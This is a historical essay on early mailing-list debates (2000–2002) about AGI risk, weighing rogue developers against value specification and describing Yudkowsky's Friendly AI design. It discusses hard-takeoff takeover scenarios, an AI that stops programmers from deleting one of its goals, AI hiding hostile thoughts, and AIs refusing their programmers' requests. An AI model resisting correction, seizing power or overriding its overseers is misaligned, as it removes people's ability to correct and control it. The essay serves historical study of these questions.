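# How early AGI safety discussion set aside the rogue-developer problem in favour of value specification

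## The two problems and the people who first argued about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. AGI safety researchers study how such a system could cause a catastrophe and how its builders could prevent one. Much of the field's vocabulary and some of its working assumptions come from a small group of writers who argued on public mailing lists between about 2000 and 2008, when no laboratory was close to building an AGI.

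Those writers considered two problems. The rogue-developer problem is the danger that the people who build or command an advanced AI will deliberately give it aims that serve themselves or harm others. Value specification is the technical problem of giving an AI the values its builders intend, so that it does what they meant. The most influential of the writers came to treat the second as the main danger and the first as a lesser one. They argued for this ordering, and others on the same lists disputed it.

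"Rogue developer" is a present-day label. Around the year 2000, people wrote about "abuse", "willful misuse" or technology in "the wrong hands", and they were mostly thinking of nanotechnology and engineered viruses. Later researchers also write about misuse, but they usually mean harm done by an AI's users, who may have had no part in building it.

### Three kinds of dangerous developer

Dangerous builders come in at least three kinds:

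- A malicious developer wants destruction. Think of a member of a doomsday cult who gives an AI the goal of killing everyone.
- A self-interested developer wants power or profit at other people's expense, like a general who commissions an AI that obeys only him.
- A careless developer means well and errs. A research team tells an AI to eliminate a disease and forgets to rule out eliminating the patients.

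Value specification concerns careless developers, while the rogue-developer problem concerns malicious and self-interested ones. People arguing about these problems switch between the three kinds of developer without noticing. For example, someone might ask what would stop a government from using an AI to make its rule permanent, and be told that almost nobody wants to destroy the world. That is true but doesn't answer the question, because the government wants to keep the world and run it.

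A developer can also have bad intentions and specify his AI's values badly. A dictator can get the instructions to his own AI wrong as easily as a philanthropist can. Better engineering would then help the dictator get what he wanted, but it wouldn't help anyone else.

### The lists and the people who wrote on them

The Extropy Institute, the Extropians' organisation, ran the oldest of the lists. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. They were transhumanists, meaning they hoped to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog that reposts an encyclopedia article, gives 1991 as the list's launch year, while a co-founder of the institute, writing for Roots of Progress, says only "the early 1990s". The list therefore likely launched in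 1991, but the evidence is thin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI born in 1979, was one of the list's most active members and soon started lists of his own. The first was for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, his announcement of the new list, called the Extropians list its original parent and relayed a repeated complaint that the Extropians list's members spent too little time on what to do now. He then started SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", his term for the most disorienting grade of future technology. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates SL4's first message to 6 February 2000.

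By then he was also thinking about an organisation. In September, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how earlier institutes had found their funders and volunteers, and added that readers could guess why he wanted to know. According to Timelines Wiki, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. His note in *The Plan to Singularity* confirms the month. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*).

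The institute's founders planned to build an AI themselves. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to design and teach the system that would become the first AI beyond human level. So when somebody on the lists asked whether the builders of an AI deserved trust, some of the people who intended to build one were taking part in the discussion.

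Ben Goertzel, who in 2001 was chief technical officer of an AI company called Webmind, was another. He set up the AGI list for discussion of general-purpose AI. He later said it started in 2004, but messages to it survive from early 2003, so he was probably off by a year or more. The term came from a call for book titles. In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". He said he found out only afterwards that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase.

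Four other people recur in the disputes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was an early member of the Extropians list. Eugen Leitl often posted to the same list. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pressed the question of whose values an AI would serve. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and another Extropians member, later brought many of the arguments to general readers in a 2014 book.

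### Seed AI, hard takeoff and Friendly AI

Three of Yudkowsky's ideas framed most of what these people argued about. He explained them in a nearly book-length work that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001.

The first is the seed AI, which Yudkowsky (2001) defined in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The improvement is recursive because a seed AI that rewrites part of its own design becomes somewhat more capable, including at redesigning itself, so it makes a larger improvement on the next round.

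If each round also goes faster than the last, the result is a hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky defined as going from human-level intelligence or below to something far above it "over the course of days or hours". He thought this was both the most likely outcome and the cautious one to plan for. In his default scenario, a single seed AI advances far faster than everything else, develops nanotechnology and potentially gains "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The builders would have to get it right the first time, because they could not count on switching off an early version that had gone wrong.

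The third idea, Friendly AI, is an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them once it can make real plans in the world. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe outward behaviour, and did not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. He did not think a long list of prohibitions would work either. He split the work into three problems: building an AI that makes a given decision correctly, one that can learn what correct decisions are, and one that wants to learn this. He considered the third problem unique to his field, because he was nearly certain that programmers would make mistakes, and an AI that wanted to get its values right would help find them.

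In his stock example of failure, someone who is incompetent but otherwise blameless asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He thought he had first heard a version of this example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

A hard takeoff gives equal reason to worry about both problems. If the first seed AI gains nearly absolute power, nobody can later correct its goals, whether they came from a mistake or from a would-be tyrant. But Yudkowsky's design work leaned towards preventing mistakes from the start. He drew up tables of pessimistic assumptions that a Friendly AI should be able to survive. He assumed that the hardware is faulty, that the AI could hide any hostile thoughts it had, that one bad AI among millions can do severe damage, and that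 the programmers "make fundamental philosophical errors". The tables have no row for programmers with bad intentions. That is a natural omission in a manual for people who already want a Friendly AI, and it would be unfair to read it as a claim that all builders are decent. Still, the engineering problem, as he posed it, took the programmers' good intentions as given.

Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the Extropians list debated AI again online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failure because developers cannot inspect the inner workings of the systems they build. The four also argued about what to do if a rogue nation builds AGI.

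### Accident and abuse around 2000

The AI writers took the distinction between accidental and deliberate harm from the nanotechnologists, many of whom they knew. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a popular book on nanotechnology, separates peaceful uses, where harm is an accident or an unintended consequence, from aggressive uses, where somebody intends it. For peaceful uses, its question is whether "fallible people of goodwill", a kinder term for careless developers, can use the technology safely.

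The Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had started in the late 1980s, tried to turn the distinction into rules. A workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 produced draft guidelines for work on molecular nanotechnology, and the drafters wanted the law to constrain both "accidental or willful misuse". They asked for engineering safeguards against accidents: replicators that cannot copy themselves in a natural environment, devices that depend on artificial "vitamins" found nowhere in nature, and blueprints encrypted so that any copying error scrambles them. Someone who wants a dangerous device can leave these safeguards out, so the drafters also proposed prosecution, audit trails and a rule that only responsible actors who had accepted the guidelines should get the means of development. They admitted that even a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective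 would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took part in a discussion of these guidelines in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in the April issue of *Wired*, argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, protected facilities, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge. Because the products of these technologies could also copy themselves, individuals or small groups could cause "accidents and abuses" on a vast scale. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". As one illustration, he cited Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless killing and releases an engineered disease in revenge.

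Joy wrote plainly about the malicious individual, but his examples of malice come from biology and nanotechnology. When he turned to intelligent machines, he worried mainly that they would replace humanity, whatever their makers wanted. The exception is a long passage he quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, with some embarrassment at finding merit in it. Kaczynski described two possible outcomes. In the first, people let the machines make all the decisions, and nobody can guess what follows. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. If that elite is ruthless, it might exterminate everyone else. The second outcome raises the problem of the self-interested developer, or at least the self-interested owner, five years before most of the debate about Friendly AI was over. Joy's remedy for all these dangers was relinquishment,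 a deliberate halt to research in the most dangerous areas. Yudkowsky rejected it the following year.

Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, gave the fullest account of the dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002), an early version of which he had presented at a Foresight gathering in April 2001. The paper defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called the sudden extinctions "bangs" and defined them as resulting from "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction", which covers both of the old categories.

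He then listed the bangs in rough order of probability, but warned that he meant the order as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, and his example is the same story of the mathematical problem and the solar system. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology is only sixth, because responsible engineers have many ways to prevent it.

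Bostrom ranked malice above error for nanotechnology, but for AI he listed only error among the bangs. He did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that nanotechnologists could already describe safeguards against accidents, such as dependence on rare feedstock, while nobody could describe an equivalent for the goals of a superintelligent mind.

Bostrom does discuss bad intentions in AI a few pages later, under "shrieks", his term for futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In one, a superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals given to it in error. The next is a repressive world government, which a small group could form "if they were in control of the first superintelligence and could select its goals". The future might then reflect only the peculiar values of the owners or designers.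 Both problems were therefore described in a peer-reviewed paper in 2002, and Bostrom thought shrieks probable enough to matter for strategy. Anyone who later gave the second problem little attention could not claim that nobody had thought of it.

In his policy advice, he was prepared to contemplate pre-emptive force against nanotechnology in the hands of "rogue nations" or lone psychopaths. But he wanted superintelligence early, since it could help with the other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later. Because that advice is only as good as the first superintelligence, it made the competence and motives of the people who build it even more important.

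### What the archives can show

Most of the evidence for how these people weighed the two questions is their own email. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable edition, began with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Such archives show who made an argument, on what day, and who answered. They have gaps, though. For example, the archive of the reconstituted Extropians list starts about a year and a half after the old one ends.

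If a writer played down the threat from bad builders because the subject was awkward for fundraising, or because he saw nothing to be done about it, the messages might not reveal that. Silence is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderation and a preference for advanced subjects over the basics. When an objection stops appearing on a list like that, its supporters may have changed their minds, grown tired of raising it, or left.

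The same message announced the first live SL4 chat, and some of the discussion moved there. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a former member, describes long arguments over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. The former member came to agree with Yudkowsky that it would be dangerous, but says some people remain unconvinced. The former member is also no longer sure who was on the list.

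## The 2000 dispute on the Extropians list over trusting AI engineers

In late September 2000, two months after Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute, members of the Extropians list were arguing in a thread called *Why would AI want to be friendly?* The builders' motives came up almost by accident. On 25 September J. R. Molloy remarked that AI projects did not need public backing because the US military was already spending millions on them. Franklin Wayne Poley (2000) answered that this "could be a nightmare" and asked what it would mean if the world's militaries were in an AI race.

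The replies were about how soon such machines could be built. Samantha Atkins (2000), another list member, thought they were at least two decades away. Poley tried again the next day, arguing that a ten-year project on the scale of the Moon landings could succeed with what was already public knowledge, and that no first-rate military could pass up the chance. Leitl (2000) objected that money could not make the work go that fast, since the computers of 2010 would be too weak and skilled people too scarce. Neither Atkins nor Leitl discussed what a general would do with an AI.

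On the morning of 29 September, a poster who signed as CYMM raised the problem of malicious developers directly. CYMM wrote that an AI would not have to be very smart to be hugely destructive, because its human author would only have to be a psychopath. CYMM also doubted that anyone could police 20,000 or so 21-year-olds working in university dorms. Leitl replied to the point about the psychopath that computer worms could cripple the internet without being smart at all. For enforcement, he suggested severe penalties and monitoring of network traffic. If a threat was convincing, he would "literally nuke individual facilities", which he thought should be standard procedure.

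### One decision, made once

Three hours later Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked Leitl whether he was really so sure that he knew better than the people running the facility. He also asked whether Leitl would still bomb them if they understood enough to create an AI, had put considerable time into Friendliness, and believed the odds were as good as they would ever get. Yudkowsky's example assumed careful, well-meaning builders, and CYMM's psychopath was no longer part of the discussion.

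Yudkowsky then gave a general argument for trusting the builders:

1. One group will create one mind, and that mind will create the Singularity. The dynamics of technology and intelligence settle this, and no policy can change it.
2. Voting and laws make sense for social interactions, which people repeat. Creating the first such mind is a single decision, made once, about an engineering problem.
3. For a decision of that kind, the best available course is "to trust the engineer who makes it". The more politics and force people bring in, the smaller the chance of a good outcome.

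He denied that he was only saying this because he expected to be on the team. He wrote that he would trust the benevolence of Eric Drexler, or of several list members he named. He would presume good intentions in any AI programmer who had not specifically shown himself untrustworthy, and he would trust the engineering competence of any successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI. In his view, scientists and engineers were mostly benevolent, though they might express their benevolence "in unsafe ways".

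Leitl did not dispute the first step. Two days earlier he had told Molloy that the only AI that counted was the first to enter a loop of self-improvement, since it would wipe out all the others. Both men assumed a hard takeoff in which one laboratory's product would decide everything, but one concluded that the laboratory's engineers should be left in peace and the other that they should be watched very closely.

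The second step is the weak one. When people deal with someone repeatedly, they can punish him for cheating, vote him out or stop dealing with him, so they can risk trusting him a little. They have none of these remedies when a decision is made only once, so they need to do all their checking beforehand. Societies usually demand more consent for decisions they cannot reverse, such as going to war or adopting a constitution. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows more easily if the decision is purely technical, like choosing the thickness of a girder, where a vote adds nothing. But choosing the aims of a mind that will remake the world is only partly a technical decision.

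Within the hour, Yudkowsky corrected his statement that he was willing to trust "to good intentions". He changed the phrase to "their good intentions", since a good outcome would also take competence. He was not enthusiastic about the competence of whoever would build the first AI, but he argued that any system of coercion would only make things worse, adding that "we are all free-enterprisers here, I hope". The appeal suited a list where a proposal to regulate AI needed more defending than a proposal to leave it alone. That same month, *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) described the Extropians as people who wanted to push every technology ahead as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way.

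### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2000) answered that afternoon by comparing two of Yudkowsky's statements. A week before, list members had discussed the Earthweb, a science-fiction novel's idea of people making decisions together through networks and markets. Alex Bokov thought it would be easier to achieve than a superintelligence and, by definition, friendly to human goals. Yudkowsky disagreed. Samantha Atkins quoted him as saying that he had no confidence in any decision-making process whose only intelligent components were humans, and that he expected the first Earthweb to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices.

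Hanson asked why people were too emotional to be trusted in a market but could be trusted in a laboratory, a view he called "the Spock theory of who to trust". He argued that if scientists did know better, other people would decline to bet against them, and the scientists would end up running the Earthweb anyway. Yudkowsky apparently thought people would not recognise who knew better, so he preferred to impose on them a choice they would not make for themselves.

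Yudkowsky replied within the hour and distinguished benevolence from competence, the distinction that matters most for the later history. He had said that people could probably trust researchers to be benevolent, not that they should trust researchers because they were benevolent. He argued that a plan that needs the winning team to mean well is not hopeless, because most people do mean well. But "*Competence* is another issue", he wrote, and he would not trust a randomly chosen AI researcher to program a Friendly AI.

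He also denied thinking that scientists were better people. He would expect good intentions from the person on the street almost as often as from AI scientists, "say, 70% vs. 80%". These were offhand guesses meant to show how small he thought the gap was, but nobody else in the exchange gave any figures.

An 80 per cent chance of good intentions leaves a 20 per cent chance that the person who makes the single irreversible decision lacks them. That danger seems too large to set aside. But the figure can also support Yudkowsky's priorities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-meaning team has a 10 per cent chance of getting the engineering right. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. Guaranteeing the builders' good intentions would raise it to 10 per cent, while guaranteeing their competence would raise it to 80 per cent. Someone who believed numbers like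 these, and knew more about programming than politics, would sensibly work on competence. Yudkowsky didn't give a figure for competence or spell out this argument, but it is the best case for what he did next.

The argument also weakens as competence improves, because bad intentions then make up a growing share of the remaining risk. If a well-meaning team were certain to get the engineering right, the only remaining risk would be the one-in-five chance of bad intentions.

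Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of imposing a choice on everyone was weaker. He complained of Hanson's "parting shot" and said that building a Friendly AI was not "running" anything, since internally it was an AI project and not a social interaction of any kind. That reply depends entirely on the word "internally", because by his own account the result would settle everyone else's future, even though writing the code may be a private matter among engineers.

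### Killing, policing and screening

The quarrel over Leitl's threat went on for more than a week. Leitl defended it by arguing that some researchers would die if he was wrong, but everyone would die if they were. On 1 October Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's error could also kill everyone, because a world that had stopped AI might be destroyed by grey goo, self-copying nanomachines that consume everything. He added that if Leitl could kill people whose technology frightened him, so could opponents of genetically modified crops, and Yudkowsky would have the right to kill Leitl for slowing AI down. Leitl answered that credible grey-goo developers would get a warhead too, that errors were unavoidable, and that the real remedy was to move people off the Earth, though even that would not protect them from a superintelligence.

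The same day, Yudkowsky posted a list of nine members under the headings "GOOD" and "EVIL". Fabulich (2000), in *Good or bad?*, thanked him for a place among the six good people but told him that such lists looked dogmatic and suggested adding reasons. As a sample reason for listing D. den Otter among the three evil people, Fabulich wrote that den Otter had said he would use any means to become the first and only immortal, though Fabulich could not remember whether this included killing. Whether or not anyone meant it seriously, this is the motive of a self-interested developer, and Fabulich attributed it to a member of the mailing list two days after Yudkowsky had said he would presume good intentions in any AI programmer.

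Hal Finney (2000), a cryptographer, took neither side. He wrote on 2 October that, to get from an AI project to the end of humanity, Leitl had to assume that the project would work, that the AI would not stall as it improved, that it would want to wipe people out, and that it would succeed. Finney thought a stall quite plausible, since a smarter brain is also more complicated and might be harder for its owner to improve. He argued that so much doubt should rule out such final measures. His argument applies equally to Yudkowsky's claim that one mind was bound to decide everything.

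Finney added a fifth assumption, that the outcome would be bad. He wrote that replacing humanity with a far more aware intelligence "may not be entirely evil", though he did not say that it should happen. Samantha Atkins thought nothing could be worse than ending humanity instead of transforming it. Hanson sided with Finney, arguing that anyone who values things for more than their human DNA could in principle prefer AIs to people. Finney and Hanson were both on Yudkowsky's list of good people. If two people on that list would not rule out replacing humanity, then knowing that a programmer is benevolent does not tell anyone what he would have an AI do.

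The participants also disagreed about who could stop a bad project. Brian Atkins (2000), a director of the Singularity Institute, pointed out that there was no equivalent of the "Turing Police", who keep AIs in check in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and that none was developing. Finney expected progress to be slow and public enough for governments to step in, and thought that Joy's essay in *Wired* was only the first of many warnings. Brian Atkins replied that no government would outlaw software that had become a huge market, and that enforcement would mean watching every line of code that every hacker typed, in an age of strong encryption. Yudkowsky asked Leitl what winning would look like if AI, nanotechnology and uploading (copying human minds into computers) were all outlawed.

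Leitl's considered position was more moderate than his opening one. As Samantha Atkins quoted him on 5 October, he wanted to cull only the most dangerous lines of research, through ordinary legislative and executive power, for as long as humanity remained vulnerable. He also proposed an early screening programme to find brilliant but pathological people and lock them up, which he introduced as proof of "how truly evil I am". Atkins replied that this would not work, because people who are not sick also make extremely dangerous decisions, and "the occasional psychopath is not the main worry as I see it". Although she had been one of Yudkowsky's sharpest critics, she agreed with him on this point. She proposed openness instead, so that other people would notice dangerous research and near-psychotic researchers early.

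### "You can't use a god"

Goertzel was the one person who did put bad people first. Brian Atkins forwarded a message from SL4 in which Goertzel wrote that he had no big concerns about an AI turning evil through motives of its own, but did worry about "evil humans using AI in evil ways". Molloy thought Atkins had written this and congratulated him on becoming realistic, but Atkins replied that he had not written it.

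Leitl replied to Goertzel that his own concerns ran "exactly the other way round". "You can't use a god", he wrote, any more than a deer mouse under a bush could use a human being. He did not consider the Singularity Institute much of a threat, since it had few resources and had sworn off evolutionary programming, in which programs vary and compete until something works. He said the real dangers were military research, people writing self-evolving worms, and researchers like Hugo de Garis, who hoped to build godlike machines that he called artilects. Leitl objected to their methods because he expected evolved software to learn stealth and cunning, whatever its developers wanted.

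Leitl, who was ready to bomb laboratories, also gave little weight to the idea that somebody might use a superintelligence for his own ends. His reason was that a dictator who cannot control his AI gains nothing from it. This is a good reason only while value specification remains unsolved, since better engineering would help the dictator too. Leitl was consistent, because he doubted that engineers could give a seed AI lasting aims. Yudkowsky was planning to do it, so for him the builder's intentions had to matter more as the engineering improved.

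Yudkowsky's safeguards did not address this. On 2 October he described what his team would look for before "the Big One". The AI should give reasonable, friendly answers in ambiguous cases and keep its Friendliness through at least one unaided change in its philosophy or design. Eventually it should be clearly more altruistic than its programmers. These are sensible tests for a team that wants to catch its own mistakes, but a team with other aims would not run them, or would test for obedience instead.

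### Who seeks, funds and commands

"Most people are benevolent" describes people in general, or at best AI scientists, but the people who end up in charge of a project to build the most powerful machine in history are not a random sample of either group. Some of them will be there because they want what the machine could give them. Programmers also do not always decide how their work is used, just as the physicists who built the first atomic bombs had no final say over where the air force dropped them. Even if all the engineers in Poley's military project were decent people, the aims would still come from whoever gave the orders. That person need not be malicious either, since an officer who wants his own country to win may be kind, honest and sincere.

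Yudkowsky said he would withdraw his trust from anyone who specifically demonstrated untrustworthiness, but the project would be closed, so outsiders would have little chance of catching its builders in bad faith. On 23 September Samantha Atkins had asked by what right "you and your nerds" would keep the technology behind closed doors. Yudkowsky explained that he had first turned away from open source when he thought about how people could misuse the early stages of a seed AI. He corrected himself in the next sentence: "Not 'misused', actually, so much as the miscellaneous economic fallout".

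A serious reply to all this, part of which Yudkowsky made, is that the people policing an AI project may be no more trustworthy than its developers. If seven in ten of the public mean well, there is no reason to expect better of whoever controls the warheads, and those people will understand the engineering less. Politics also attracts the ambitious at least as strongly as AI research does. This is a good argument against handing the decision to Leitl, but a weaker one against the milder checks raised in the same weeks, such as openness, or the limits that list member James Rogers wanted on an AI's resources until contingency plans were in place.

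The number of projects matters too. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if people had to trust a thousand teams to create a thousand AIs, "we'd be doomed". If each team independently has an 80 per cent chance of meaning well, which was Yudkowsky's own guess, the chance that all of them do is about 33 per cent for five teams, 11 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for twenty. He avoided this problem by holding that only the first AI would count.

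Samantha Atkins raised two objections to that argument on 30 September. She did not believe that only a single AI would matter, and if more than one does, the arithmetic applies. She also asked why, even if one AI did win, a team with white hats would get there before one with black hats, "or simply gray", when many teams would be trying. With a single winner, the chance of good intentions stays at 80 per cent however many teams compete, but only if good intentions have no effect on a team's speed. They probably do have an effect. A team that does not care about Friendliness can skip that work, and a military can outspend a charity, but the best researchers may prefer to work for people they admire. Yudkowsky's argument needed an answer to Atkins's question, and he did not give one in what he told Hanson or Leitl.

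On 9 October Hanson conceded to Leitl that it was hard to argue against caution, but said he believed AIs would grow slowly enough to learn to reciprocate. If so, the situation is a repeated one after all, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning voting and laws have a place in it. Hanson argued this at much greater length in 2008.

### The reversal on force

In March 2023 *Time* magazine published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said states should shut down the big computing clusters, track sales of specialised chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary. In 2000 he had told Leitl that merely saying such things made life less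 pleasant for everyone.

His view of developers' competence had changed most. In 2000 he assumed that a team able to build an AI would understand it well enough to deserve some trust, if it cared about Friendliness. By 2023 companies were training capable systems that he described as giant inscrutable arrays of numbers, so building a system was no longer evidence of understanding it. He now thought the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like the conditions of 2023 was the death of everyone on Earth.

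Enforcement had also become easier to imagine. Brian Atkins had pictured police reading every hacker's code, but the leading systems of 2023 needed warehouses full of chips from a handful of manufacturers, and governments could locate those warehouses. Yudkowsky could also answer the question he had put to Leitl about what winning would look like. A ban would buy time for safety research, which he thought might take thirty years or more.

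He could fairly say that he had never endorsed private killing. In October 2000 he objected that Leitl's rule would license anybody to murder anybody, and in 2023 he was asking states to act under an international agreement. But in 2000 he had also rejected "any system of coercion", and a treaty backed by the threat of bombing is such a system. It looks much like the temporary, state-run culling that Leitl had settled on by the end of the thread.

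Yudkowsky gave little weight to the builders' motives both before and after he reversed his position. In 2000 he thought people could mostly presume good intentions, and in 2023 he thought good intentions would not help. He wrote that the United States should make clear to China that it was not seeking an advantage, because a technology this dangerous "can have no true owner". Leitl had earlier made much the same point about using a god.

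## Creating Friendly AI (2001) and the question of military projects (2002)

In the autumn of 2000, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians to trust whoever built the first AI. The following June he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a design that he hoped would make much of that trust unnecessary. He tried to describe an AI that would end up with the same values whichever team wrote it, a property he called programmer independence.

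Yudkowsky put the requirement most plainly in the FAQ at the back of *Creating Friendly AI*. To "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" he answered "Absolutely nobody!" He wanted a mind that could reason about morality at least as well as the wisest person in history, with Martin Luther King as his model, rather than a machine that took orders from a particular team. Once the AI had grown up, its programmers' morality would carry no more weight than anyone else's. It would be as ready to refuse their requests or doubt their statements as a stranger's. If they had passed on a prejudice without noticing, the AI would eventually test the belief, find it false and drop it. This would work even for a prejudice in the source code, because a seed AI can read and rewrite its own code.

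Members of the Extropians list had treated the question of whose values an AI should have as political. Yudkowsky answered it with a design requirement. An AI that met this requirement would give the requests of a general who had commissioned it no more weight than those of anyone else among the world's six billion people.

He also thought such an AI would leave people little to fight over. One of his conditions was that any individual's stake in the remaining choices should be tiny compared with the gain everyone shared. He imagined the AI offering each living person a six-billionth share of the Solar System. That might satisfy a developer who wants wealth or a long life, but it offers nothing to one who wants to rule other people.

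### Three ways to correct a programmer

Yudkowsky proposed three mechanisms for getting from the programmers' values to values that did not depend on the programmers. The mechanisms have forbidding names, but the idea behind each is fairly simple.

External reference semantics is meant to keep an AI from resisting correction. Suppose an AI has three final goals, and its programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that if it lets them, it will later pursue only two of its three current goals, so it stops them. Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, called "Friendliness", which the programmers know more about than it does. What they type is then evidence about Friendliness, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

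He worked through an example. The AI thinks that some action is 90 per cent likely to be Friendly. It also expects that:

- if the action is Friendly, the programmer will probably say so, will almost never call it unFriendly by mistake, and will otherwise say nothing;
- if the action is unFriendly, the programmer will object nine times in ten and will approve it by mistake one time in a hundred.

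In 100,000 possible worlds that fit these expectations, there are 9,000 where the action is unFriendly and the programmer objects, and 9 where it is Friendly and the programmer objects. So if the AI hears an objection, the probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9 per cent. Approval raises the probability that the action is Friendly to 99.86 per cent. Silence raises it slightly, to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to object to an unFriendly action than to praise a Friendly one.

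The AI also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. If the AI cut off its programmers, it would lose the chance to improve those odds.

**Shaper/anchor semantics** deals with programmers who are mistaken. A shaper is anything that produces a person's moral conclusions, such as a belief in equality or a dislike of arbitrary exceptions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the shapers as well as the conclusions, so that it could work out where a conclusion had gone wrong. An anchor marks a judgement that the programmer cannot fully explain, and the AI looks for the reasons behind it.

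In Yudkowsky's example, somebody proposes that an AI should give half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most people would ask why, and the proposer answers that such people give 90 per cent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. Suppose a programmer sincerely believes this and types in the rule. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI would keep the programmer's underlying principle, that unequal treatment needs a reason, but replace the false statistic with a true one, leaving the rule without support.

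**Causal validity semantics** extends this to the AI's whole design. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that sets out to type "friendly" and finds it has typed "frqendly". Unless it has some reason to think the new word is better, it corrects the typo. He wanted the AI to treat a bug or a badly conceived goal system in itself the same way, as an error that arose between what the programmers intended and what they produced, and to repair itself into what they ought to have written. If they came to regret the entire architecture, it should be able to agree with them and change that too.

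Programmer independence also required a target that did not belong to any one programmer. Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers: mental equipment shared by nearly all humans, abilities and emotional strengths that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and ideas. He wanted the finished AI to rest on the first two layers and not on the programmer's personal layer. He argued that if everybody on Earth could be superimposed, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, since each person's favour somebody different, while altruistic wishes would reinforce each other. For example, if 95 per cent of people think an equal split of the Solar System is fair, the 5 per cent who each think they should get all of it will not change the result. He reworked this idea in 2004 as coherent extrapolated volition.

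Private greed tends to cancel out, but prejudices that large groups share, such as contempt for the same minority, do so less because they also reinforce each other. Yudkowsky would have answered that most such prejudices come from false beliefs or rationalisation, which the AI would remove. He may have been right, but he was guessing, because nobody had ever seen human morality without its errors.

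### When the programmer lies

Each of the three mechanisms assumes that somebody meant well and that a mistake occurred afterwards. Yudkowsky did consider what would happen if the programmers were lying.

He saw that a lie does far more damage than an error. Honest mistakes are mostly independent, so an AI that catches its programmers in one can still use the methods they taught it to check for others. If it catches them in a lie, it has to suspect everything that might have helped it to detect the lie, "right down to the last line of source code". It also has to suspect their assurances of trustworthiness, since liars give the same assurances. He called this a philosophical crisis and did not claim to know how it would end. If the lie concerned something basic, nearly everything in the goal system might collapse, and the outcome would depend on whether the AI had learned anything about Friendliness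 that did not require trusting the programmers.

In a footnote, he suggested that the AI might still consider *Creating Friendly AI* fairly reliable if the Singularity Institute "had nothing to do with the fiasco". He was picturing another team that deceives its own AI, which then falls back on his document. This could happen only if the deceivers had already built in enough of his design for the AI to notice the deception and care about it.

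A developer with bad aims has no reason to be so obliging. The protection varies with the developer:

- An honest but careless developer who installs the mechanisms gets exactly what they are for.
- A sincere fanatic who installs them would probably lose control of his AI, since it would correct his false beliefs and discard whatever was peculiar to him.
- A liar who installs them is gambling that the AI will not find him out.
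- A developer who wants obedience can leave them out, and nothing in the design can stop him.

Yudkowsky wrote that if the design worked, the programmers' freedom would shrink to "a single, binary decision; will this AI be Friendly, or not?" Teams that answered yes would all arrive at the same AI, so programmer independence makes it unimportant which well-meaning team wins. But his statement allows for teams that answer no, and those are the teams the rogue-developer problem concerns.

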